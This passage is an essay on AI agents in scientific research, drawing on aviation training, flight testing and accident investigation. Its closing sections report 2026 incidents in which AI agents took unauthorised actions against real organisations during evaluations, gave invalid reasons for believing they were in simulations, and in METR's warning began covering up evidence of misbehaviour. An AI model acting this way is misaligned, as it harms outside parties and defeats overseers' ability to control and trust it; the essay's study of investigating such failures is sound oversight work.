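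The last proposal is to teach people when to disengage. Pilots learn that they should always understand what the automation is doing and, if they don't, reduce it step by step until they do. A researcher puzzled by an agent's analysis could ask for smaller steps, then run the code, then redo part of the work by hand. Researchers have far more time for this than pilots, but sometimes they can't do the work themselves. Nobody can read nine million papers, and a mathematician can't take over a proof without understanding it.

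People also have to notice when they are lost. Requarth doubts that even experienced scientists can tell, in the moment, whether a struggle is productive or just frustrating. Rules could help more than self-awareness. He describes 2021 experiments at Harvard in which people relied less on AI if, for example, they had to commit to an answer before seeing its suggestion. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most.

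### What an examination could grade

An examination for AI-assisted research could start with planted errors, because a skill is easiest to grade when the examiners know the right answer. A candidate would receive an agent's finished analysis with its data and code. The examiners might have added a query that drops half the data, or a mean where the question called for a median. They should also include some sound analyses, or a candidate could score full marks by objecting to everything. The score would combine the share of errors found with the number of false alarms.

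*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* mentions a study in which undergraduates did significantly worse at finding and correcting errors in AI-generated code than at programming tasks their instructors had designed. Researchers therefore seem to need separate practice and tests for checking code, because a test of writing it would be a poor substitute.

Candidates could also analyse a data set without AI. Simulated data would be best, because the examiners would know the true answer and nobody could look it up. The examiners would have to supervise the room, though. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, about 25 per cent did despite an explicit warning. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording and confirmed that nobody in the no-AI group was cheating.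 An oral examination is another safeguard. One commenter in the review of graduate students' discussions said their university had added one partly because students were using AI to interpret their findings.

Passing such a test would be imperfect evidence of good judgment at work, because candidates would know that some analyses contained errors, and scientists get no such warning in routine work. Examiners could reduce this problem by hiding test cases in normal work, with the laboratory's consent, and removing them before anyone relied on them.

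An examiner can't grade a choice of research question against an answer key. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that experts who review the same manuscript agree only weakly. A field may also need decades to find out whether a question was worth asking. An examiner could check whether a candidate knows the earlier work and can say what result would change their mind, which would catch careless choices but wouldn't identify the best ones. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) asks how a hiring committee should evaluate a young scientist whose abilities developed in an AI-driven laboratory. A planted-error test would measure the applicant's ability to check work, but not the quality of their ideas.

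### AI agents take the controllers' test

Examiners can assess AI agents once a profession has agreed on good practice, as in air traffic control. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, put two AI agents through a version of the assessment for trainee controllers at NATS, a British air traffic control company. Human trainees take a five-month course, in which they practise on about 30 exercises set in fictional airspace and then face exercises they haven't seen.

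The agents could use the practice exercises too. They then controlled traffic in three hidden half-hour simulations. An instructor watched each run, graded it in several areas and gave written reasons. A separate assessor read the reports and made the final decision. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass. The trial left out communication, such as correct radio phrasing, and personal qualities such as resilience.

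One agent, Hawk, followed rules that its developers drew up largely from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searched for efficient routes by repeatedly adjusting its plans. Neither was a language model. In January 2025 Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which means handing aircraft to neighbouring controllers as agreed, and Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas. The developers revised Hawk using the assessor's comments, and in August it was satisfactory in controlling, planning and coordination but still failed on safety.

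Hawk failed even though it had kept the aircraft far enough apart throughout, at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. An examiner who looked only at that outcome would have passed it, but trainees must also give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they gave no more afterwards. The assessor found six occasions when Hawk had not ensured this, and one unsafe instruction.

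A mature standard lets an examiner fail a candidate who got the right result in an unsafe way, and tell the candidate what to change. A research examiner could similarly fail a chemist who reported the correct result but skipped the control experiment. Examiners can't distinguish sound work from luck using only final scores, such as the number of proofs completed or results reproduced.

The standard also works when there is no single correct answer. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they graded agents as consistently as they graded people. This agreement is far from perfect but still useful, and it probably depends on the instructors sharing an idea of good technique. Scientists share such ideas about how to run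 a control experiment, but they agree much less about which of two promising hypotheses to pursue.

The course is only the first stage of a controller's training, so even a pass would not have qualified Hawk to direct real aircraft.

### Do researchers still need these skills?

Most scientists have given up many manual skills, such as working out logarithms or fitting curves by hand, without obvious harm. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that the thin evidence of deskilling from AI has to be weighed against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) goes further and describes directing agents as a new skill, comparing it to bioinformatics, which combined biology with computing in the 1990s. The comparison is plausible, but the researchers were reflecting on their own pilot project and did not test whether their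 old skills had declined.

The human checks that AI might replace were never very good. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, peer reviewers detect fewer errors than people commonly assume, and researchers in a 2018 study could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent of 204 papers from the journal Science. An AI agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. If such concerns are correct, allowing only humans to check results would leave more errors in the literature.

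However, laboratories can't get reliable checks by only adding more models. The same review describes a panel of nine AI judges that made so many of the same errors that it was worth only about two independent votes. A person less accurate than any of the nine judges could still be more useful than a tenth model if they make different mistakes.

Direct comparisons go out of date quickly. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which teams led by AI did substantially worse at finding errors in code and data, but today's models are far better at programming. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an agent that repeats published research, failed to reproduce several results its developers were confident were sound. The developers want humans to keep practising replication even after such agents become reliable.

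A researcher can safely give up a skill if something else reliably catches the errors that skill used to catch. The proof checker Lean does this for invalid steps in a formal proof. Nothing comparable yet catches the error when an agent chooses the wrong average for the research question but calculates it correctly.

Heidari and Mohseni ask only that the scientific community as a whole retain the necessary skills, so each scientist doesn't need all of them. A field could train a few people to work without AI and let everyone else delegate, but nobody has worked out how many specialists it would need.

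## Can fixed procedures serve work that seeks something new?

Airlines write standard procedures so that any two crews will do a task the same way. If every scientist in a field worked the same way, they would probably make fewer careless mistakes, but they might also make fewer discoveries, because some discoveries come from people trying things their colleagues considered a waste of time. The most serious objection to using aviation as a model for research is that standard procedures reduce the variation that discovery depends on.

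### The case against procedures

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploring new possibilities, which includes experiment, play and risk-taking, from exploiting what an organisation already knows, which includes refinement and efficiency. Organisations need both, but exploiting tends to get more of the money and time because its rewards are faster and more certain. A laboratory that becomes very good at one technique has less reason to try another, even if the other would eventually work better.

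James March, who taught at Stanford's business school, tested part of this idea in a simulation. An organisation of 50 people holds official beliefs about 30 facts. Its members gradually adopt those beliefs, and the organisation updates them by copying the members who know more than it does. When members conformed quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation stopped learning before it had corrected all its errors. It learned most when members conformed slowly and it quickly copied the members who knew more. When members conformed quickly, replacing some of them with newcomers helped, because the newcomers knew some different things, even though they knew less on average.

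The members in this simulation cannot run experiments. They learn about the world only through each other's beliefs, so they can never correct a mistake they all share. Scientists can test a shared belief, which should make their shared mistakes easier to correct.

March also argues that standardising work makes it more reliable but may lose the best results along with the worst. Suppose the quality of research projects follows a bell curve, and a new procedure raises the average by half a standard deviation while narrowing the spread by 30 per cent. Measured against the original curve, projects at least two standard deviations below average would fall from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 5,600, but projects at least three standard deviations above average would also fall, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 5,600.

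An airline would accept that trade, since passengers gain nothing from a brilliant landing. A scientific field that owes much of its progress to a few exceptional results might lose more than it gained. But a procedure that prevents only bad results leaves the chance of an excellent one unchanged.

Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi, professors at Wang's business school, apply a similar argument to AI that runs research from start to finish. "The scientific system thrives on inefficiency," they write in Science, according to Kellogg Insight (2026). They count failed attempts and duplicated work among the sources of discovery, and they expect automated research to produce more output but explore less. It is hard to say how much inefficiency science needs, because people learn from some failed attempts, while others only repeat a failure that another laboratory never published.

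### How tradition makes surprises visible

In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, spoke at a conference in Utah on identifying scientific talent. The psychologists there stressed divergent thinking, the freedom to go off in different directions. Kuhn replied that science also needs convergent thinking, which means working within a settled tradition using methods everyone accepts. He called the conflict between the two an "essential tension". Scientists need divergent thinking to come up with fundamentally new theories, but they also have to stay with a theory long enough to make progress, which takes convergent thinking.

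Kuhn also pointed out that work within a tradition has repeatedly overturned it. People who know exactly what to expect can tell when something is wrong. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 arcseconds (roughly one hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicted. They could detect such a small discrepancy because they had spent generations applying the same theory with great precision. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

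Kuhn's argument is a good answer to the claim that shared methods prevent discovery, but it doesn't settle how many of its methods a laboratory should keep fixed. Wray (2024), in *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science*, adds that Kuhn assumed scientists work individually within isolated disciplines. A team from several disciplines, or an AI agent trained on the literature of all of them, might find new ideas in another field's tradition without breaking with its own.

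### Accepting a study before its results exist

Research already has some fixed procedures, so researchers can check whether these suppress novelty. One of the strictest is the Registered Report, a type of article that a journal reviews before the researchers do the study. Reviewers assess the question and the proposed methods. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the researchers follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check only whether the researchers followed the plan and interpreted the results responsibly.

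Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

Psychologists are very unlikely to be right 96 per cent of the time, unless they mostly test things they already know. More plausibly, many failed predictions never reach print, or researchers try different analyses until one gives a positive result. The format may not cause the whole gap, because researchers may choose it for hypotheses they doubt, such as a disputed finding they want to repeat.

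Registered Reports fix their methods in advance, yet their results are more varied than those of ordinary papers. This counts against the objection that fixed procedures prevent novelty. Failed predictions are a kind of surprise, and ordinary publishing seems to hide most of them.

Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington led a second study, on whether Registered Reports are dull, in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the Registered Reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals. Reviewers rated the question and methods before they read the results.

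In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Registered Reports scored higher on average than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. They did substantially better on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. They scored only slightly higher on the novelty of the question and on whether the findings would inspire new research, and the true difference there could plausibly be anything from a modest advantage for Registered Reports to a small one for ordinary papers.

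These ratings provide no evidence that fixing the plan in advance makes the questions less original. But the researchers had chosen the format, and those with open-ended projects probably published elsewhere, so the study can't show what would happen if journals required Registered Reports from everyone. The Center for Open Science also promotes the format. Most of the journals that offered it in 2021 were in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences.

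Nobody can register a chance observation in advance. A biologist who notices that the bacteria around a patch of mould have died has already made the discovery, or at least the interesting part of it, but can still register the experiment that tests whether the mould was responsible.

### A checklist that nobody checked

Many journals also ask for reporting checklists, which list the details a paper should contain so that readers can judge the work. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for animal research. The checklist covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random and whether the people measuring the outcome knew which group each animal was in.

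The trial randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2015 into two groups. For one group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where their manuscript covered each item. It handled the other group as usual. The authors, academic editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors then examined the 672 accepted papers.

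No paper in either group met all the guidelines. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved, with the share of papers that properly described how the researchers kept their animals rising from 52 to 74 per cent.

This is not very surprising, because nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and papers went ahead even if their authors ignored two requests to fill one in. As with surgical checklists, a completed form was poor evidence that anyone had done what it described. The checklist also came too late to improve the experiments. If researchers hadn't assigned their animals at random, it could at most prompt them to say so. Hair and colleagues mention more encouraging results from ten Nature journals, where reporting improved after the checklist became compulsory.

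The journal accepted 39 per cent of the manuscripts in the checklist group and 40 per cent of the others, so the checklist doesn't seem to have kept unusual work out. But we can't infer much about the effect of a strict checklist from one this weak.

### Checking claims and choosing questions

A rule that chemists must run a control experiment applies equally to conventional and radical ideas, because it governs only how they check a claim. The proof checker Lean is an extreme case, since it rejects every invalid step but will accept a valid proof of a theorem that no mathematician had thought of. The objection that fixed procedures hinder new ideas is much stronger against rules about which questions people may ask.

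A rule about checking can also limit which questions get studied. Reviewers of a Registered Report judge whether the question is important, so they can stop a study because they find it silly. Expensive checks have a similar effect, because a laboratory that had to run a large registered study for every idea would test fewer ideas and probably choose the safest. It makes more sense to let people try ideas cheaply and informally, then require stricter checks before anyone else relies on the result.

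AI developers have started to automate the judgment of novelty. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe systems that score an idea by its distance from known work, or by whether it connects two concepts that nobody has linked before. Other systems ask a language model whether an idea is new. Each method favours one notion of novelty. A small change to a familiar system, for example, would get a low score for distance even if it had large consequences.

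Nobody has a reliable formula for judging how interesting an idea is, either. In the SciMuse project, more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,000 AI-generated ideas, but Mario Krenn, who worked on it, says the team still can't explain what makes an idea interesting. If a laboratory let agents discard ideas below some score, it would be choosing its questions by a standard that nobody understands. Checkpoints that require evidence for a hypothesis before anyone has tested it can cause the same problem, because the most original hypotheses usually have the least evidence.

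### Does AI narrow research?

AI is more useful for some questions than for others, so scientists may end up asking a narrower range of questions even if no rule tells them to. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in Nature in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and it identified about 311,000 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI.

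A second model turned each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. The researchers then took samples of AI papers and of other papers and measured how wide a region each sample covered. The region for AI papers was 4.63 per cent narrower. It was narrower in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as crowding, in which many people respond to one popular result without building on each other's work. Individual scientists have little reason to avoid the crowd. Those who used AI published three times as many papers per year and received 4.8 times as many citations as those who didn't, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

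The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not by itself show that AI is shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, as the study describes it. AI papers could cover a narrower range than the rest and still add new topics to the total. A language model may also rate papers that share any method as more similar because their abstracts use the same vocabulary. It would help to know whether papers that use, say, electron microscopes cluster in the same way.

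Most of the AI in the study was also much older than today's agents. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for recognising images. The researchers have only preliminary results for large language models and acknowledge they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Their best explanation for the narrowing is that AI needs data, so scientists use it where data are plentiful. If that is right, AI that supplies missing data could have the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the period after July 2021, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Biologists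 had moved towards less-studied proteins, but there was no sign yet that early-stage drug development had followed.

The two findings are compatible. AlphaFold gave researchers predicted protein structures they lacked, at almost no cost, and the researchers decided how to use them. An agent that searches existing data sets for promising questions is more likely to lead researchers to the same ones.

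### Agents with the same ideas

Kellogg Insight quotes Wang as saying that AI's long-run value will depend partly on "how differently [agents] 'think' from each other". The evidence so far suggests that agents tend to think alike.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over several weeks, each agent's posts became less varied, and different agents' posts became slightly more alike. These agents had no experimental results to surprise them, so the finding may not apply fully to research.

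The same paper reviews earlier work on how alike AI-generated ideas are. In one brainstorming study, 94 per cent of the toy designs that people produced with AI overlapped in concept, while none of the designs by people working without AI did. Another study found that more than 70 language models gave similar answers, and attributed the similarity to the training that makes them helpful and agreeable. A laboratory therefore can't count on getting different ideas by using models from different companies.

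Some Moltbook agents did stay distinctive. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 agents' owners and surveyed 53. The owners of the more varied agents cared more about novelty, supplied broader material and changed it when the output became repetitive. The most distinctive agents often had material from their owners' peculiar experiences and interests. Intervening more often made no difference by itself. The owners weren't a random sample, and people who like novelty may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that an approval button won't make an agent more original.

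Brian Uzzi tried a simpler comparison with his students. They had four minutes to list ten words as different from each other as possible, and then asked an AI bot to do the same. The class average matched the bot's score, and a few students beat it easily. Uzzi concludes that AI tends to produce unexceptional ideas. However, some students will nearly always beat a bot that matches the class average. A fairer test would compare the best students' lists with the best of many lists from the bot.

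Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, argue that agents can combine familiar ideas and explore an existing field, but can't yet transform it by changing its basic assumptions. They reason partly that language models predict what people would probably write, which is a weak argument because human scientists also learn from existing work. They concede that it may be impossible to test for this kind of creativity. OpenAI's mathematics results from six months later show that AI can find things nobody had found before, but people had posed those problems.

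March's work suggests one way to get more variety. Several independent projects often do worse on average than one well-coordinated project, but their results vary more, so the best may be better. A laboratory could have groups of agents work on a problem separately, with different background material, and compare their ideas only at the end. This would use more computing power and produce more bad ideas, which someone would have to sort through.

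Others want to build the search for novelty into the AI. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a summary of the Nature study from James Evans's research group at the University of Chicago, calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise" that extend what scientists can observe. Developers can already measure one kind of surprise by calculating how much a new observation changes a model's probability estimates. But a broken sensor can also change them greatly. An agent that looks for surprises would therefore need fixed checks more than an ordinary agent does, so that it can reliably tell a discovery from a fault.

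### How test crews approach the unknown

Aviation also has flight test, a way of working when nobody knows what will happen. Wang compares the scientist to a pilot in command, and Ong's team borrowed mainly from airline operations. Nobody seems to have proposed flight test as the model for research with AI agents, but it is closer to research than a scheduled flight is, because its crew flies to learn something.

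In the United States, a manufacturer can fly an unproven design under an experimental certificate, which the FAA issues for specific purposes such as research or showing that a design meets its standards. The aircraft can't carry paying passengers, and test flights must take place over open water or thinly populated land, away from heavy air traffic. These rules allow more uncertainty about the aircraft than airline rules do, but limit how many people it can hurt.

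Before a flight, engineers use calculations, wind tunnels and simulators to predict how the aircraft will behave. The crew starts with conditions everyone is fairly confident about, then makes the tests harder in small steps. One danger they look for is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the air and can tear off a wing within seconds. The crew flies at a moderate speed, deliberately shakes the wing and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. If it dies away as predicted, they go slightly faster. If it lasts too long, they stop, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

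People outside the test team review the plan for anything dangerous. The plan states which readings will end a test, so the crew doesn't have to decide in the air, when they want to finish the job, whether an odd reading matters.

Flight test procedures mostly fix how people check a design, and they leave engineers to decide what to design. A test team can use the same methods on a conventional business jet or a rocket plane. The procedures also give the team a clear way to notice surprises, because the team has written down what it expects.

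### The Gulfstream G650

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two engineers on board. They had been testing take-offs with one engine at idle, to simulate an engine failure. As the aircraft lifted off, its right wing stalled, and the wingtip hit the runway.

Gulfstream had predicted how fast the aircraft should be flying by the time it was 35 feet above the runway. In earlier tests, the aircraft kept exceeding that speed. The team treated the difference as a problem with how the pilots were flying, and tried increasingly aggressive techniques to reach the predicted speed. The NTSB later found that the prediction was too low.

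Gulfstream had also overestimated the angle to the oncoming air at which the wing would stall near the ground. On two earlier test flights, the aircraft had rolled unexpectedly during take-off. According to the NTSB, thoroughly investigating either incident could have revealed the mistake, but Gulfstream continued testing without a thorough investigation. The cockpit's stall warning relied on the same estimate, so the crew got no warning before the wing stalled.

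The team had the predictions and small steps that flight test requires, but its response failed when the results didn't match the predictions. The NTSB also criticised Gulfstream for pursuing an aggressive schedule without making sure that responsibilities were clear and safety controls worked. A research group with a deadline could easily do the same with an agent, asking it to keep adjusting an analysis until the result agrees with the hypothesis.

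### SpaceShipTwo

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built to take Virgin Galactic's customers to the edge of space. Its tail could rotate upwards into a position called the feather to slow its descent. Locks held the tail in place during the climb, and the copilot was supposed to unlock them once the vehicle reached 1.4 times the speed of sound.

On 31 October 2014, during the vehicle's fourth rocket-powered flight, the copilot unlocked the tail at about 0.8 times the speed of sound. At that speed, the forces on the tail were strong enough to push it up by themselves. The vehicle broke apart over the Mojave Desert within seconds. The copilot died, and the pilot parachuted to the ground with serious injuries.

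The NTSB blamed Scaled Composites for not protecting the vehicle against a single human mistake. The company had analysed what would happen if parts of the feather system failed, but assumed that pilots would operate it correctly. The copilot had to complete several tasks from memory in a few seconds, under vibration and acceleration that the simulator didn't reproduce and that he hadn't experienced recently.

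Outside review didn't correct this. SpaceShipTwo flew under an experimental permit from the FAA's commercial space office, which had noticed that Scaled Composites' analysis didn't meet the requirements on human error. The office waived those requirements, although the company hadn't asked it to. The NTSB found that the FAA granted the waiver without establishing whether the other safeguards would stop a single mistake from destroying the vehicle. Virgin Galactic later added a device that prevents crews from unlocking the tail at the wrong time.

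The test plan set a speed for unlocking the tail, but a busy person had to remember it. A laboratory robot's fixed limits, such as a maximum temperature for a reaction, shouldn't depend on anyone's memory.

### What a laboratory could borrow

Some research could follow the flight-test method quite closely. If an agent proposed a new chemical reaction, the laboratory could predict the temperature and yield, test a tiny amount, and scale up only if the results matched. An agent analysing data could start with simulated data, then use a small part of the real data, and finally all of it. If a result fell outside the expected range, the agent would stop until a person had looked at it. That person might find a mistake or the first sign of something new.

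The comparison with flight testing has limits. Speed and height are numbers, so a test team knows what a small step is. Ideas have no similar scale, and a modest change to a hypothesis can take the research in a completely different direction. Test crews also know what a good aircraft should do, even if they don't know whether the one they are testing will do it. Exploratory research may have no prediction to compare results with, and forcing people to invent one could make them overlook anything it didn't cover.

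Flight test is also expensive because mistakes can kill people, which isn't true of most data analyses. A laboratory that held a safety review before every analysis would explore much less. The full method makes sense for hazardous or irreversible experiments, and perhaps for results that many others will use. Private attempts that take little time or money need little more than a note of what the researcher expected.

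An aircraft manufacturer can stop testing once a design is finished, but the model behind a research agent keeps changing, so a laboratory would have to repeat some of its tests after each change.

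## Who would investigate when an AI research tool fails?

The NTSB worked out why the G650 and SpaceShipTwo crashed, and other test teams could read its findings. Research has no comparable body. In 2006 the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers on the shapes of proteins after finding that a program written in his laboratory had reversed a sign in the data. Other scientists had cited the earliest paper, from 2001, hundreds of times. Chang discovered the fault only because a Swiss group published a structure that contradicted his. No outside body was responsible for finding out why the program had gone unchecked for five years, or whether other laboratories were making the same mistake.

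Aviation handles tool failures well when investigators are independent of everyone involved, can get the records, don't assign blame, and can share the lessons with everyone who needs them. Most of science's arrangements for investigating failures fall short on at least two of these conditions.

### Retractions and misconduct inquiries

Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable. Under the guidelines most publishers follow, the purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. An editor has no power to demand records and is only partly independent, because the journal accepted the paper. In May 2020 The Lancet published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in Covid-19 patients, based on hospital data from the company Surgisphere. Independent reviewers never got to examine the data because Surgisphere refused to give them the full set. The refusal was enough to discredit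 the study, and three of its four authors retracted it 13 days after publication.

Editors usually explain in a retraction notice what was wrong with the paper, but seldom why nobody caught it. Retraction also carries a stigma, whatever the guidelines intend, because it groups scientists who retract a paper over a software fault with many who retract for proven or suspected misconduct. When Ferric Fang and colleagues examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers in 2012, they attributed 67 per cent to such misconduct and 21 per cent to error.

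Misconduct offices have better access to records but a narrower job. US federal rules limit research misconduct to fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering or omitting data) and plagiarism. In biomedical research, a university normally investigates its own researcher, and the federal Office of Research Integrity reviews the result. The university can take notebooks and computers, but it is looking for someone to blame, and the definition of misconduct excludes honest error.

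A scientist who unknowingly published data that an agent had invented would usually have made an honest error. The federal rules also cover recklessness, meaning indifference to a known risk, so a scientist who knew that the agent sometimes invented data and didn't check might be guilty of misconduct. Either way, the inquiry is about the scientist, and nobody has to find out why the agent invented the data or who else is using the agent.

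*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv has started to sanction people who submit papers with unchecked AI errors, such as references to papers that don't exist. Sanctions are reasonable for a mistake an author could find in a minute, but they would be a poor way to learn about mistakes that careful authors miss, because those authors would have a reason not to report them.

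### The Texas Tech explosion

At least one inquiry in American science has resembled an air accident investigation. On 7 January 2010 a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when an explosive compound he was preparing detonated. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency modelled on the NTSB, investigated. The board can't fine anyone, and claimants can't use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

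The student had made a serious mistake, but the board also asked why it had been easy to make. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams for such compounds. They passed it on by word of mouth, and the university had no system for making sure students knew about it. The student and a colleague made about ten grams, a hundred times the limit, to have enough for all their tests from a single batch. Two earlier incidents in the same research groups had injured nobody, and the university hadn't recorded them in a way that let others learn from them.

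The board recommended that Texas Tech set up a system for reporting incidents and near misses. It also asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, which the society did. One accident therefore led to advice for chemists everywhere, although the board couldn't require anyone to follow it.

This was the board's first investigation of a university laboratory, though it had collected information on about 120 explosions, fires and chemical releases at universities and other research facilities since 2001. The board might investigate an explosion caused by a laboratory robot run by an AI agent, but it has no authority over an agent that produces a false result.

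### Two AI incidents investigated by those involved

The closest published AI cases come from developers and testers, not scientific laboratories. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation when AI agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all of these actions.

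AISI published its first account on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. Annex 13 gives countries 30 days for a preliminary report on an air accident. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed that agents had gone beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs, and that it had found no resulting harm. It also acknowledged its own mistakes in giving the agents open internet access, setting up some tasks incorrectly, and having no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and admitted that it hadn't reconsidered this quickly enough.

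The institute promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

On 23 October AISI (2026) and Anthropic (*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026) published separate analyses of the model's part in the incident. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each was investigating an event it had helped to cause. Their partly conflicting interests offer some protection against bias, because AISI looks better if the model was at fault and Anthropic looks better if the test was. However, AISI needs developers to switch off safeguards for its tests, so it also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

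Outsiders can verify some of this account. GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of that activity had broken its rules. Outsiders mostly have to trust AISI on other matters, such as whether the institute found every unauthorised action. In August it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, but the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope.

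The other case involves Anthropic alone. On 9 October the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One incident involved a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The owner of an affected website can check its own records, but only Anthropic could search its models' transcripts for other incidents.

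### How a first account can be wrong

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own evaluations. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. In September, it withdrew that interpretation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and further experiments suggested that the models' reasoning had been biased.

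The company had also missed a fourth incident. Its original search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some from tests that had internet access. Staff found these while assembling records for METR, so preparing for the outside investigation improved the company's account. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious. There were too many flagged transcripts for people to read, so the review relied on Claude to find Claude's own misconduct.

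Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response. The company has added more thorough monitoring, made its test environments more secure, and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than a cockpit voice recording. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the AISI incident, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that a situation was simulated. It recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model wrote that it thought it was in a simulation. A laboratory should be equally cautious about an agent's explanation of why it excluded data.

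### What an outsider adds, and on whose terms

The best evidence for outside investigation comes from an incident, also in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI released its own report alongside METR's.

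METR wants it to become normal practice for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

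Investigators also need records that the agent hasn't altered. METR's *Updates* warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect the tools that record it as carefully as other critical security systems. Just as a flight recorder has to survive a crash, a research agent's log has to be safe from the agent, so it should be stored where the agent can't edit it.

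METR currently investigates by agreement with the company concerned, and the terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report. The company had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. A few weeks later, METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Aircraft manufacturers can take part in accident investigations, but they have no such veto.

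METR has broader terms for its investigation of Anthropic's own July incidents. Staff may share confidential information with METR, and the initial eight weeks can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. This access is generous, but another company could refuse to grant it.

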